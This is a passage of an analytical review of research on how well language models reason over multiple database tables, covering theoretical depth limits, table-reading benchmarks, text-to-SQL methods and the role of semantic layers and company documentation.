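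The theorem applies to single lookups as well as joins. Peng and colleagues remark that g hardly matters to the proof. The same argument covers a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", provided that the answer must appear at the last token. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) concerns another single lookup, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and repeats whatever came after it. The difficulty is therefore how much one layer can fetch, whether or not the question involves two tables. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) derives a similar one-layer limit for state-space models, a rival design, so the difficulty isn't unique to transformers.

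Peng and colleagues state that their composition bounds apply only to models with one layer, whereas real models have dozens. They suspect that deeper models share the weakness, but they support this with examples they call anecdotal.

### Deeper models and longer chains

With more layers, a model can do the two lookups one after the other instead of at once. An early layer can attach the customer number to the order, and a later one can use that number to fetch the city.

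Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, worked out how many layers a chain of lookups needs. Their task uses a string of letters such as "baebcabebdea". The last letter is a. The previous a has a b after it, so the answer after one step is b. The b before that one has a c after it, so the answer after two steps is c. For k steps, a transformer with

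⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers is enough, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two steps take three layers, and 16 steps take six. The number grows slowly because the layers can combine results. Once each position holds the result of one step, the next layer can join two of these into a two-step result, the layer after that can produce four-step results, and so on.

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so Sanford and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They trained small transformers on chains of up to 16 steps, using strings of 100 letters drawn from a four-letter alphabet. The models answered without writing out intermediate steps. Models with four layers handled chains of up to four steps, those with five layers handled up to eight, and those with six handled all 16. Inside the trained models, the attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results in the proof.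 The experiment shows that transformers can learn to follow links, although it used four letters rather than thousands of customer numbers, and the models were trained only on this task.

Fewer layers probably won't be enough for long chains. Assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, Sanford and colleagues show that a narrow model's depth must grow with log k when k grows with the length of the text. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the hardness argument to models with any fixed number of layers, but the task also gets longer with depth, so a model with L layers is given a sequence of L compositions. Few database questions need dozens of lookups in a row.

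A model can also get around the limit by writing out the steps. It can write "order 102 belongs to customer 1" and then look up customer 1 as a separate question. Peng and colleagues agree that this plausibly solves a single composition. They also prove that for long chains a one-layer model needs a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)). The chain in their proof has a length of one-hundredth of the same square root, so the theorem only requires the steps to grow in proportion to the number of lookups, as they would for a person working on paper. Sanford and colleagues find the same for their task, where a one-layer model needs about one written step per link unless it is very wide, and that many steps are enough.

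### Why a fixed query is not a deep problem

Database theory gives another reason to doubt that joins are too hard for language models. *Work-Efficient Query Evaluation in Constant Time with PRAMs* (2023) studies queries on an idealised computer with many processors and a shared memory. For several common kinds of query, the number of parallel steps doesn't grow with the number of rows. In the shop, nine processors could compare the nine pairs of customers and orders at once, and a bigger shop would need more processors but no more steps. If processors add up the matching amounts in pairs, the number of steps does grow, but only with the logarithm of the number of rows.

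This applies to a fixed query, whose number of joins stays the same as the tables grow. Some questions have no fixed number of joins. For example, the number needed to check whether two people are connected through a chain of friends depends on how long the chain is in the data. A third theorem by Peng and colleagues covers problems like this and does hold for any fixed number of layers. It rests on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about computer memory, and it applies only to inputs above some unknown size. They add that it matters only when the number of steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length. A query that goes from payments to orders to customers takes far fewer steps than that.

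So none of these theorems shows that a deep model, or one that writes out its steps, can't join two tables. They also don't show that today's models do it well, because a network that could represent the right procedure may never have learned it.

### How well do models read several tables?

In *TQA-Bench*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models whole tables as text and asked questions about them. They took ten databases, seven of them from BIRD, and cut each down to four sizes while keeping the links between tables intact. The sizes are labelled 8K to 64K, but the smallest takes up 4,000 to 6,000 tokens and the largest 32,000 to 48,000. Tables average about 40 rows at the smallest size and 310 at the largest.

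The questions come from 140 hand-written templates of seven types. A program fills in the names and numbers and computes the answer, and the model chooses from four options. Each figure below is the percentage correct at 8K and then at 64K, from about 100 questions per type:

| Question type | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 94 → 95 | 94 → 95 | 94 → 93 | 94 → 93 |
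| Find the top item | 93 → 97 | 91 → 94 | 94 → 91 | 89 → 88 |
| Count | 99 → 98 | 95 → 58 | 96 → 75 | 79 → 45 |
| Sum | 100 → 100 | 91 → 57 | 99 → 82 | 85 → 47 |
| Average | 95 → 94 | 87 → 73 | 95 → 80 | 79 → 71 |
| Compare two quantities | 100 → 100 | 95 → 91 | 98 → 92 | 88 → 84 |
| Correlation | 90 → 98 | 58 → 54 | 85 → 58 | 48 → 52 |
| All questions | 96 → 97 | 87 → 74 | 94 → 82 | 80 → 69 |

Longer tables barely affect accuracy on lookups, but accuracy on counts and sums falls steeply for every model except Gemini. A lookup needs only the right row or two, while a count needs every matching row, so one mistake can make it wrong. Wu and colleagues also saw accuracy drop on very long tables in MMQA. Models seem to have more trouble covering many rows exactly than following a link.

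Gemini 3.1 Pro shows no such problem at these sizes, and newer models have overtaken it, so the claim that language models can't reason over several tables of a few hundred rows is out of date. The 5% of lookups it misses may be due to a faulty question template rather than the model. All four models in the table score 94% or 95% on at least one size, and none scores higher. Each lookup template supplies five of the 100 questions, so one faulty template would cap scores at 95%.

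But many of the questions don't test joining. Qiu and colleagues list an average "join depth" of 1.55. Two of the databases have only two tables but average 1.5 and 1.71, so the measure probably counts tables rather than joins. In that case, at most 55% of the questions need more than one table. One that doesn't asks for the description of an air carrier with a given code, which is in the same table as the code.

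A separate experiment isolates the join better. On the airline database at 8K, five small models answered the same 1,400 questions twice, once with the original tables and once with the necessary tables already merged into one. All five did better with the merged table. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 35% to 55%, and GPT-4o mini, the best of the five on separate tables, rose from 48% to 54%. The gap was largest on questions that asked for a count or the top item. Having to join tables therefore lowers small models' accuracy when they read the tables. Part of the gain may have come from not having to choose the tables, since the merged version contained only the relevant ones. Qiu and colleagues didn't run this comparison on their strongest models, but Gemini's overall score leaves little room for merging to improve it.

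### How much does written reasoning help?

Two of the models in the table, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, share a base model, but R1 was trained further to reason at length before it answers. The extra reasoning made no difference on lookups, where both scored 94% at 8K and 93% at 64K. On counts, R1 scored 96% against V3's 79% at 8K, and 75% against 45% at 64K. On correlations at 8K, R1 scored 85% against 48%.

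If composing two lookups were the hard part, lookups that cross tables should also have improved, but they had little room to because V3 was already close to the apparent ceiling. R1's reasoning helped with tasks that have many small steps, such as ticking off rows and keeping a running total. R1 still lost about 20 points on counts as the tables grew, so writing out the steps reduces mistakes without eliminating them.

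This pair can't show what happens without written steps, because V3 could also write some before choosing an option. A cleaner test would give one model pairs of tables that need exactly two lookups and have it answer twice, first with only the answer and then with written steps.

### Four options make the arithmetic easier

For numerical questions, the three wrong options are always the right answer multiplied by 0.25, 2 and 3. If the Lisbon total is 80, the options are 20, 80, 160 and 240, and a model that misses an order and gets 50 would probably still choose 80. This may also explain why averages held up better than sums, since a few rows give a fair estimate of an average, but a sum depends on how many rows there are.

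Qiu and colleagues tested how much the options help by removing them for GPT-4o mini at 8K. Accuracy on the same 700 questions fell from 61% to 34%, with the largest drops on counts, averages, sums and correlations. They didn't repeat this with a stronger model, so Gemini's 97% shows that it gets close to the right number, but it may not always get the exact number.

Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, had already objected to the multiple-choice options in an earlier version of the benchmark. They asked for open answers, had another model judge them, and rewrote some unclear questions, such as "Where is the 16S21E21G001S?", which became a question about which county a water station is in. They also used smaller tables (1K to 8K). GPT-4o mini's accuracy on sums fell from 55% at 1K to 15% at 8K, but it still got 64% of lookups right at that size.

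The other four models in the study have seven or eight billion parameters, and their results look suspicious. On lookups, Llama 3.1 fell from 76% at 2K to 50% at 4K and 12.5% at 8K. In TQA-Bench, a Llama model of the same size got 86% at 8K when given four options. GPT-4o mini scored only 18 points lower on lookups in the study than in TQA-Bench, so the lack of options is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points for Llama. Software that cut off long prompts would produce the same pattern, so these falls are weak evidence about reasoning.

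### Missing values, duplicates and shuffled columns

Wolff and Hulsebos then damaged or rearranged the tables in three ways. They deleted one value that the answer depended on, copied some rows to other places in the same table, or shuffled the order of rows and columns. These are the percentages correct before and after each change:

| Change | Llama 3.1, sums | Llama 3.1, averages | Qwen 2.5, sums | Qwen 2.5, averages |
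|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value missing (4K) | 16 → 8 | 17 → 11 | 13 → 16 | 11 → 19 |
| Rows duplicated (2K) | 41 → 20 | 36 → 17 | 30 → 31 | 36 → 20 |
| Order shuffled (2K) | 41 → 30 | 36 → 28 | 30 → 28 | 36 → 32 |

Shuffling the columns is the most direct test of symbolic reasoning in the table, because column order doesn't affect the result of a database query. Both models lost accuracy, by 2 to 11 points, so they weren't applying a fully exact rule. But the losses are modest, and both models are small and old.

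The other two changes, duplicated rows and missing values, test something different. An ordinary SQL sum would also count the duplicated rows twice, because the database has no instruction to ignore them. To spot them, a model has to suspect that a repeated row is a mistake, and the models mentioned the duplicates in only 6% to 27% of their answers. For missing values, Wolff and Hulsebos effectively set the missing value to zero when computing the correct answer. This gives the same sum as leaving the value out, but not the same average. SQL's average function leaves missing values out, so some answers that followed this standard rule may have been counted as errors. The models mentioned the missing value in about half of their answers on sums and averages, and that mention may matter more to a reader than the number.

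### Does it matter that accuracy hardly changes with joins?

In *Same Content, Different Representations*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) compared models on the same content in two formats. One was an ordinary table. In the other, a program turned some of the columns into sentences, so a customer's row might hold the number 1 and the text "Ana lives in Lisbon". Some models answered directly from the tables, while other systems wrote SQL.

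Turning some columns into sentences barely affected the scores of the models that read the tables. GPT-4o went from 45% to 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52% to 51%. A basic system that wrote SQL fell from 69% to 39%, because a query can't filter on a city column that no longer exists. Failed joins weren't the main cause of that drop. The instructions for choosing which columns to convert excluded identifiers, so most of the columns used for joining probably stayed as they were.

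The study's finding on joins is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues explain it in two conflicting ways. Averaged over both formats, GPT-4o scored 43.5% on questions about one table and 42.7% on questions about several. In the main text, they call models that read tables "largely insensitive to join structure" and take this as a sign that the models can't make much use of the links between tables. In an appendix, they say the lack of a significant difference suggests "robustness to table joins".

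Taken at face value, the result favours the second reading. If a model were bad at joining, questions that need a join should be harder for it. But the two groups of questions come from different sources. The single-table questions are from BIRD and a collection of web tables, and the multi-table ones are from MMQA, so equal scores could mean that the MMQA questions are easier in other ways. A fairer comparison leaves out the web tables and simple lookups, and separates tables by length, with 100 rows as the dividing line. These are the percentages correct on ordinary tables:

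| Questions | GPT-4o, reading | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | Basic SQL system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one table (BIRD) | 46.9 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| Short, several tables (MMQA) | 53.4 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| Long, one table (BIRD) | 21.3 | 41.3 | 62.6 |
| Long, several tables (MMQA) | 19.9 | 35.5 | 71.7 |

The SQL system scored about nine points higher on the MMQA questions at both lengths. Zhang and colleagues credit its ability to run joins, but needing a join doesn't make a question easier. More likely, the MMQA questions are easier for other reasons, in which case the gap in SQL scores roughly measures how much easier they are.

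By that measure, joins barely hurt the models that read short tables. Both models improved by six or seven points, nearly as much as the SQL system. On long tables, they got slightly worse while the SQL system improved, which suggests that having to read several long tables lowers scores by perhaps another 10 or 15 points. However, MMQA's long tables may simply be longer than the single long tables, which could also explain the drop. Length has a much larger effect than joins, since Gemini lost 35 points between short and long single tables. In one of the study's examples, the models had to find the youngest user in a single table with hundreds of rows, and those that read the table returned arbitrary numbers.

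The experiment with merged tables is better evidence than either reading because it kept the questions the same. It showed that small models lose accuracy when they have to join tables, so "insensitive" is too strong, and the small difference in this study is no evidence of a weakness. Although the prompt told models to give no explanation, GPT-4o got 53% of the short multi-table questions right, so it could often combine tables without writing out any steps.

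### What changes when the model can run code

Weak symbolic reasoning explains much of the difficulty for models that read tables, but mostly on questions that involve many rows. Older and smaller models follow a link to a single row quite reliably, but they miss rows or add incorrectly when a question depends on hundreds of them. Longer reasoning reduces these errors, and at least one 2026 model makes almost none on tables of about 300 rows.

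A database doesn't make these errors, so most of them should disappear when the model writes a query instead. Qiu and colleagues tested this on the same questions, giving the models only the schema. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with SQL fell from 81% at 8K to 75% at 64K, a smaller drop than when it read the tables. Table size shouldn't affect how well a model writes a query. Accuracy may still have dropped because a wrong query is less likely to return the right count by luck when there are more rows.

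They also conclude that writing SQL works less well than having the strongest models read the tables. R1 did score higher by reading, with 94% at 8K and 82% at 64K. But it had four options to choose from when reading, while its SQL queries had to return the answer itself. GPT-4o mini is the only model tested with open answers for both methods. At 8K, it got 34% right by reading and 56% by writing SQL.

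Access to code doesn't guarantee this benefit. When GPT-5.1 could run code as well as read the tables, its score at 64K rose from 74% to 77%, and its accuracy on counts rose only from 58% to 63%. A program can count rows perfectly, so the model either seldom used one or gave it faulty input. If the tables are only in the prompt, the model has to copy them into the program, and it can skip a row while copying as easily as while counting.

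Writing a query itself takes some reasoning. With SQL, GPT-4o mini answered 77% of the count questions at 8K but only 2% of the correlation questions, while R1 answered 90% of the correlation questions. Both types of question use the same databases, so the difference probably comes from building a statistical formula out of simpler operations rather than from the joins. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues reviewed failed queries on BEAVER, they found about twice as many mistakes in grouping and sorting as in joins.

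When a model can run code, row multiplication is the join error that weak reasoning best explains. The database won't detect the error, so to avoid it the model has to deduce in advance, from the fact that an order can have several payments, that the sum will be too high.

Choosing the wrong columns is a different kind of mistake. A database given the condition cust_id = pay_id applies it correctly and returns the wrong total. Following rules more accurately would not prevent this, because rules about symbols don't determine which numbers identify customers. The model has to infer that from what the columns mean, which is why accuracy fell when Tang and colleagues removed the column names.

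## Is missing information about the data to blame?

The rival explanation is that models reason well enough but lack information about the data. The shop's schema doesn't record that the `client` column holds customer numbers, or whether a sales total should include orders that were later cancelled. An employee would know both, but a model has to guess, because it can't work out an unrecorded decision by reasoning.

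If missing information is to blame, the same model should do much better once it has that information. Researchers can also spare the model the join, for example by joining the tables in advance, which should help if the joins themselves are the obstacle. Earlier results are mixed. Models linked columns less accurately when researchers removed the names, but data agents did about as well on average without hints about the keys as with them.

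### Supplying the declared links

The smallest piece of information a prompt might lack is the foreign key, which declares how two tables link. In *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023), Gao and colleagues added declared foreign keys to the prompts of several models. Execution accuracy on Spider usually rose, but by less than three percentage points. Most links in Spider are easy to guess from the column names, so the keys added little information.

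The links between tables are harder to guess in BEAVER, where annotations with the correct joins doubled ReFoRCE's accuracy. The annotations also included the right tables and columns, so it is still unknown how much the links alone helped.

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, says that models often invent joins or leave them out when the prompt doesn't state how tables relate, but it doesn't measure how often. The SQLens results fit this claim loosely, since invented links were rare on BIRD, where the databases declare their keys.

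### Semantic layers and knowledge graphs

A company can also document much more than its keys in a semantic layer, a maintained description of what the data mean, with approved joins and definitions of business measures. For the shop, it might define "revenue" as the sum of amount with each order counted once, list "buyer" as a synonym for "customer", and allow Customers and Orders to join only on client = cust_id. A model asked for revenue by city then has to pick "revenue" and "city", and software can write the join. The idea is older than language models. Looker launched in 2012 with a language for defining each measure once (Talisman, 2026, *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers*).

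A knowledge graph records similar facts as a network of things linked by relations, such as a customer who "placed" an order or a payment that "settles" an order. An ontology is the formal list of the kinds of things and relations that the network may contain.

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) made this approach popular. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob wrote it at data.world, which sold a data catalogue built on knowledge graphs. They asked GPT-4 questions about an insurance database. It answered 16% correctly by writing SQL and 54% by querying a knowledge graph laid over the same data. With SQL, it failed every question that needed more than four tables. A year later, Allemang and Sequeda added a check that compared each query with the ontology and sent errors back for repair, and accuracy rose to 72%.

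The graph gave GPT-4 readable names as well as explicit links, and it changed the query language, so the 38-point gain can't be attributed to the links alone. The result also comes from a model that is long out of date.

A newer comparison shows a much smaller gap. *Text-to-SQL vs semantic layer* (Winks, 2026) reports a benchmark by dbt Labs, a company that sells a semantic layer, in which models scored 64.5% by writing SQL directly and 72.7% through the layer. It also reports that both methods reached 100% on questions within the layer's scope, but that figure probably comes from a different set-up. If direct SQL got every question in scope right and scored 64.5% overall in the same test, the scope would cover at most 64.5% of the questions, and the layer would have had to answer some questions outside its scope to reach 72.7%.

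Winks also cites a system that combines the two methods and scored 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow. That is a very high score for this benchmark, but it doesn't show how much the semantic layer contributed.

LinkedIn built its knowledge graph partly with software, from schemas, documents, past queries and code. Dave and colleagues report that experts judged about 53% of the resulting system's answers correct or close to correct. So even with a rich description of the data, at a company with the means to maintain one, nearly half of the answers were not close to correct.

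### Past queries and written descriptions

The largest reported gain from added information comes from *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026), which tests an agent on one company's sales and marketing data. Sikaria's team collected 107 questions that colleagues had asked and found each answer by running a correct query on a frozen copy of the data. They then put the questions to the agent more than 150 times, changing one kind of context each time. The agent always had the same tool for running SQL and the same step limit. A program marked the answers, requiring counts to match exactly and amounts to be within half a percent.

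With only the table definitions, the agent got 32% right. Documentation, hand-written semantic views and an ontology raised that to at most 44%. The agent reached 83% with a set of metrics that software had extracted from analysts' past queries and checked against the data.

Sikaria gives separate results for the 61 questions that need a join. Subtracting those from the totals gives the results for the other 46:

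| Context | All 107 questions | 61 with a join | 46 without a join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% | 59% |
| Best written description | 44% | At most 18% | At least 78% |
| Metrics from past queries | 83% | 82% | 85% |

When the model had only the table definitions, it did far worse on questions with joins than on those without. Written descriptions helped a good deal on questions without joins but very little on questions with them. The mined metrics almost closed the gap between the two, so poor joining ability probably doesn't explain the gap by itself.

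For example, one question was how much potential business a conference had influenced. With only the table definitions, the agent gave a figure 4.4 times too high. It added up every deal for every person, so if a customer account sent three people, it counted that account's deals three times. It also included deals that began before the conference and people who registered but didn't come.

The first mistake is row multiplication. The other two are missing filters, which no schema would show because they depend on how the company chose to define "influenced". Questions that need a join may involve more decisions of this kind. Semantic views normally state how tables join, and if the hand-written ones did, knowing the join conditions was not enough.

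The content of the information mattered more than its form. When the team wrote the same metrics in English instead of SQL, accuracy fell from 84% to 75%, still far higher than with the other descriptions. All of that drop came from questions with joins. A SQL query specifies which tables to join and where to remove duplicates, but an English sentence such as "count accounts that attended" leaves the model to work these out.

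There is reason to be careful with the 83%. Sikaria has written as a staff member on the blog of Atlan, which sells software that supplies context to data agents, and Winks works there too. Atlan gains if companies believe that context matters more than the model.

The bigger concern is that the past queries may have contained the answers. The test questions came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts, and the metrics came from the company's dashboards and the queries those analysts had run. Someone had probably already written a query for many of the questions. Unless the team removed those queries before extracting the metrics, the agent could often reuse a finished calculation.

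That would still be useful, since employees ask many of the same questions again. But it would only show that an agent can look up a join, which is much easier than working out a new one. On BEAVER, past queries made little difference to Gwimm and Eisenach's results. A fair test would give the agent only queries from before a certain date and ask questions that nobody had answered by then.

### Adding the joins afterwards

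UNJOIN, by Ganesan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *UNJOIN*, adds no information. Instead, it lets the model ignore the joins at first. A program lists the columns of all the tables as if they belonged to one big table, with the original table's name in front of each. The model then writes a query for this imaginary table. For the Lisbon total, that would be:

```
SELECT SUM(Orders.amount)
FROM shop
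WHERE Customers.city = 'Lisbon';
```

The query can't run, because no table called shop exists. Next, the model receives this draft and the real schema, and rewrites the query with the necessary joins. A program then corrects any table or column names that the model slightly altered. One version does all this in a single prompt, and another uses separate prompts.

Ganesan and colleagues tested the method on the questions in Spider and BIRD that need more than one table. They call their measure "exact match", but it counts queries that return the right answer, so it is a form of execution accuracy. These are the percentages on 443 Spider questions:

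| Model | Best ordinary prompt | UNJOIN, single prompt | UNJOIN, separate prompts | Merged table, no rewriting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.9 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.3 | 69.6 | 77.1 | 58.1 |

The gain is about eight points for GPT-4o. For the other two models it is three points or less, which could be chance, and Llama did worse with the single prompt. Existing systems that divide the work in other ways did about as well with GPT-4o. DIN-SQL scored 75.6% on Spider, and RSL-SQL scored 54.3% on BIRD, against UNJOIN's 51.7%. So GPT-4o seems to benefit from handling the question in stages, but leaving the joins until last has no clear advantage.

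The last column of the table shows an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Here the model saw the merged table and had to write the final query directly, without the rewriting step. Ganesan and colleagues take the low scores as proof that this step is needed to connect the tables correctly. But only 14.6% of GPT-4o's queries ran. The model had no plain description of the real tables, so many of the failures were probably badly formed queries rather than wrong joins.

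UNJOIN also reportedly finds the right tables and columns far more often than an ordinary step-by-step prompt, but the scores for the ordinary prompt can't be right. With that prompt, Llama supposedly found only 41% of the necessary tables, yet answered 75% of the questions correctly. A correct query normally has to use every table it needs, so the real share of tables found must be much higher and the improvement smaller.

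UNJOIN also leaves the model to choose the join conditions, so it can't show what happens when nobody asks the model to join. Ganesan and colleagues describe remaining failures involving ambiguous questions, unusual phrasing and confusion between similar columns, such as a singer's "Name" and "Song Name", but they don't say how common each was.

### Preparing the joins in advance

CoeusBI, which Baidu uses for its own business data, goes further. Lian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoeusBI*, have a language model prepare joined views before anyone asks a question. A view is a stored query that people can use like a table. The shop could have this one:

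```
CREATE VIEW OrderDetails AS
SELECT order_no, amount, name, city
FROM Orders JOIN Customers ON client = cust_id;
```

The OrderDetails view already contains the join, so a model only has to add up amount where the city is Lisbon to get the Lisbon total. But the view has to contain the right tables. If it also included Payments, the total would again be 130, no matter how simple the model's query was.

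To create the views, a model first describes what each table is for, what people are likely to ask about it and how it relates to other tables. It can use company documents that explain terms such as DAU (daily active users). A second prompt turns the descriptions into views. The process took 22.5 minutes to produce 84 views for the 11 databases in BIRD's development set.

Lian and colleagues gave these views to DIN-SQL and left everything else the same. This is one of the most direct tests of whether joins cause the failures, because the views remove many of them from the task. The first two rows show results with DeepSeek-R1. The third is for one of the BIRD databases, about a student club, with GPT-5.5 both creating the views and writing the queries:

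| Questions | Needing a join, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 77% → 48% | 61.7% → 63.4% |
| One of Baidu's business lines | 91% → 26% | 6.0% → 23.5% |
| Student club | 78% → 3% | 75.9% → 78.5% |

DIN-SQL's classifier labeled which questions needed a join, so those shares are estimates. The views removed nearly every join from the student club questions, but the model got only four more of the 158 right, and 34 were still wrong. Across BIRD as a whole, they removed joins from almost 30% of the questions, and accuracy rose by less than two points. If joins caused most of the failures on BIRD, both gains should have been much larger.

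The views helped far more on Baidu's data, which has wider tables and more specialised terms. But a view can include company knowledge as well as joins, so part of the 17-point gain may come from clearer columns. Even with the views, only 23.5% of questions were answered correctly. About 74% of all questions no longer needed a join, so at least two-thirds of those must still have failed.

Three data analysts also wrote views for the student club by hand, which took about eight hours. Average accuracy across three models that used the views was 78.1% with the analysts' views and 80.4% with the best automatic ones, compared with 75.7% without any. These differences amount to a few questions each, but they show that automatic views can be about as good as manual ones on a small, well-documented database.

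### What else CoeusBI changes

The complete CoeusBI system does much better than DIN-SQL with views. On a separate set of 171 questions from Baidu, CoeusBI scored 86.5%, while MAC-SQL scored 59.1% and DIN-SQL scored 28.7% with the same model. The marking was more lenient than usual because database administrators could accept an answer that differed from the reference if it served the user's purpose.

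CoeusBI searches for one suitable view and then for the relevant columns in it. The model fills in a form with fields such as the measure, the filters and the time range instead of writing SQL, and a compiler turns the form into a query by fixed rules. For measures that models often get wrong, staff can add a column with the calculation built in. The column for daily active users, for instance, always counts each user once, so the model doesn't have to remove duplicates.

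In one ablation, removing the views and the search for columns cut accuracy on BIRD from 71.4% to 23.7%. The form has no field for a join, so without views the system can probably answer only questions about a single table. By the classifier's estimate, 23% of BIRD questions are of that kind, which is close to the 23.7% accuracy. The drop therefore shows that this system can't work without views, but the gain of less than two points for DIN-SQL is a better measure of how much views help on BIRD.

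The form itself contributed more than that. CoeusBI scored 70.6% on BIRD with the model XiYanSQL-QwenCoder, and 62.8% when the same model wrote SQL directly in the final step.

Other ablations suggest that joining tables in advance partly replaces the difficulty of choosing joins with that of choosing columns, because it puts more columns in one place. Views at Baidu can have more than 200 columns. When the search returned 10 candidate columns instead of 50, accuracy on the 171 questions fell from 86.5% to 67.8%. Removing the entries that translate company jargon into columns lowered accuracy only to 83.0%.

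Prepared views also have limits, because some questions need data from several views. CoeusBI passes these questions to human experts. The experts' queries then help improve the views, so the system gradually gains the joins that people turn out to need.

### Rules in company documents

A model that has all the joins it needs may still not know how a company defines profit. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use documents that explain such rules. Its 1,066 questions come from one company's finance, treasury, personnel and other departments, and an estimated 96% can't be answered from the question and schema alone. Experts wrote the reference queries, a short note of the rules behind each one, and a longer document that contains those rules among other material.

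Eight systems answered the questions, first with only the schema, then with the long document, and finally with the short notes. The best was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Experts also answered a sample of 212 questions under the same conditions:

| | Schema only | With long document | With short notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all questions | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
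| Claude Code, sample | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Experts, sample | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

Missing information clearly matters, since the notes tripled Claude Code's accuracy and raised the experts' by 50 points. The notes also helped more than the documents that contained the same rules. Liao and colleagues conclude that models struggle to find what they need in a long text, but the documents average only about 4,000 tokens, which is short for a current model. Models may struggle more with recognising which rules apply to a question than with the amount of text.

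The most important result is that experts with the notes could write 84% of the queries, while the agent with the same notes could write only 20%. The experts also had background knowledge that no note contained, so this gap doesn't measure reasoning alone. Even with only the question and schema, they did five times as well as the agent.

Results on the finance questions suggest that the notes were still missing something. Even with the notes, the eight systems together answered almost none of the 351 finance questions correctly. The experts missed only 34 questions in the whole sample, so if a third of the sample was about finance, they must have answered at least half of those correctly. Since all eight systems are strong, the most likely reason they failed is a convention that the experts took for granted, perhaps about which columns a report should contain. Without the finance questions,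 Claude Code's accuracy with the notes would be about 32%.

Long join paths also can't be the main cause of the low scores, because the benchmark has 35 tables in 15 groups, or little more than two tables per group. The queries are long for other reasons, such as comparing periods and computing one result from another.

### Errors that remain

Liao and colleagues sorted 982 wrong queries by Qwen 3.6 Max according to their main error:

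| Main error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 54.6% |
| Wrong scope, such as the period or department | 14.4% |
| Wrong aggregation | 10.0% |
| Everything else, including joins | 21.1% |

The last row combines join errors with faulty syntax, calculations, classifications and missing measures, so joins account for well under a fifth of the failures unless the other four were very rare. The aggregation row may also include some failures in which a join multiplied rows. It isn't clear how much information the model had when it made these errors, because their total, 982, doesn't match the number of failures in any of the three conditions.

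Missing knowledge about the data is likely to cause errors in a query's filters. A filter may need the exact code the company uses for a closed account, or the condition that excludes internal transfers. Even a model that has read the rule must still apply it to the right column. The agent in the conference example made two such filter errors and one join error.

An agent may not use information about the data even when it has been recorded. In an account of its own data agents, Anthropic lists three common sources of error: a term such as "active user" may have several meanings, the definitions may be out of date, or the agent may fail to find the right information even though it is there and properly labelled. Like definitions, past queries can go out of date. From a log that predates the shop's change of customer numbers, a model would learn a join that no longer works.

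It is less clear whether better information or better models would help companies more. dbt Labs concluded from its work on a benchmark for data agents that more context would bring the biggest gains. Sikaria reports that an open-weight model started eight points behind another but overtook it once it had past queries. Yet on the Data Agent Benchmark, most recent improvement came from a newer model and better agent software.

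The difference probably depends on what an agent can find out for itself. On the Data Agent Benchmark, an agent can find a changed prefix or a misspelled award number by looking at the data, and stronger models do this better. No query would reveal whether a company counts people who registered for a conference but didn't attend. For joins, the most useful information is therefore an approved query or measure that specifies which columns match, what each row represents and what to count only once. A list of foreign keys specifies only which columns match, which may be why it helps so little when the column names are already clear.
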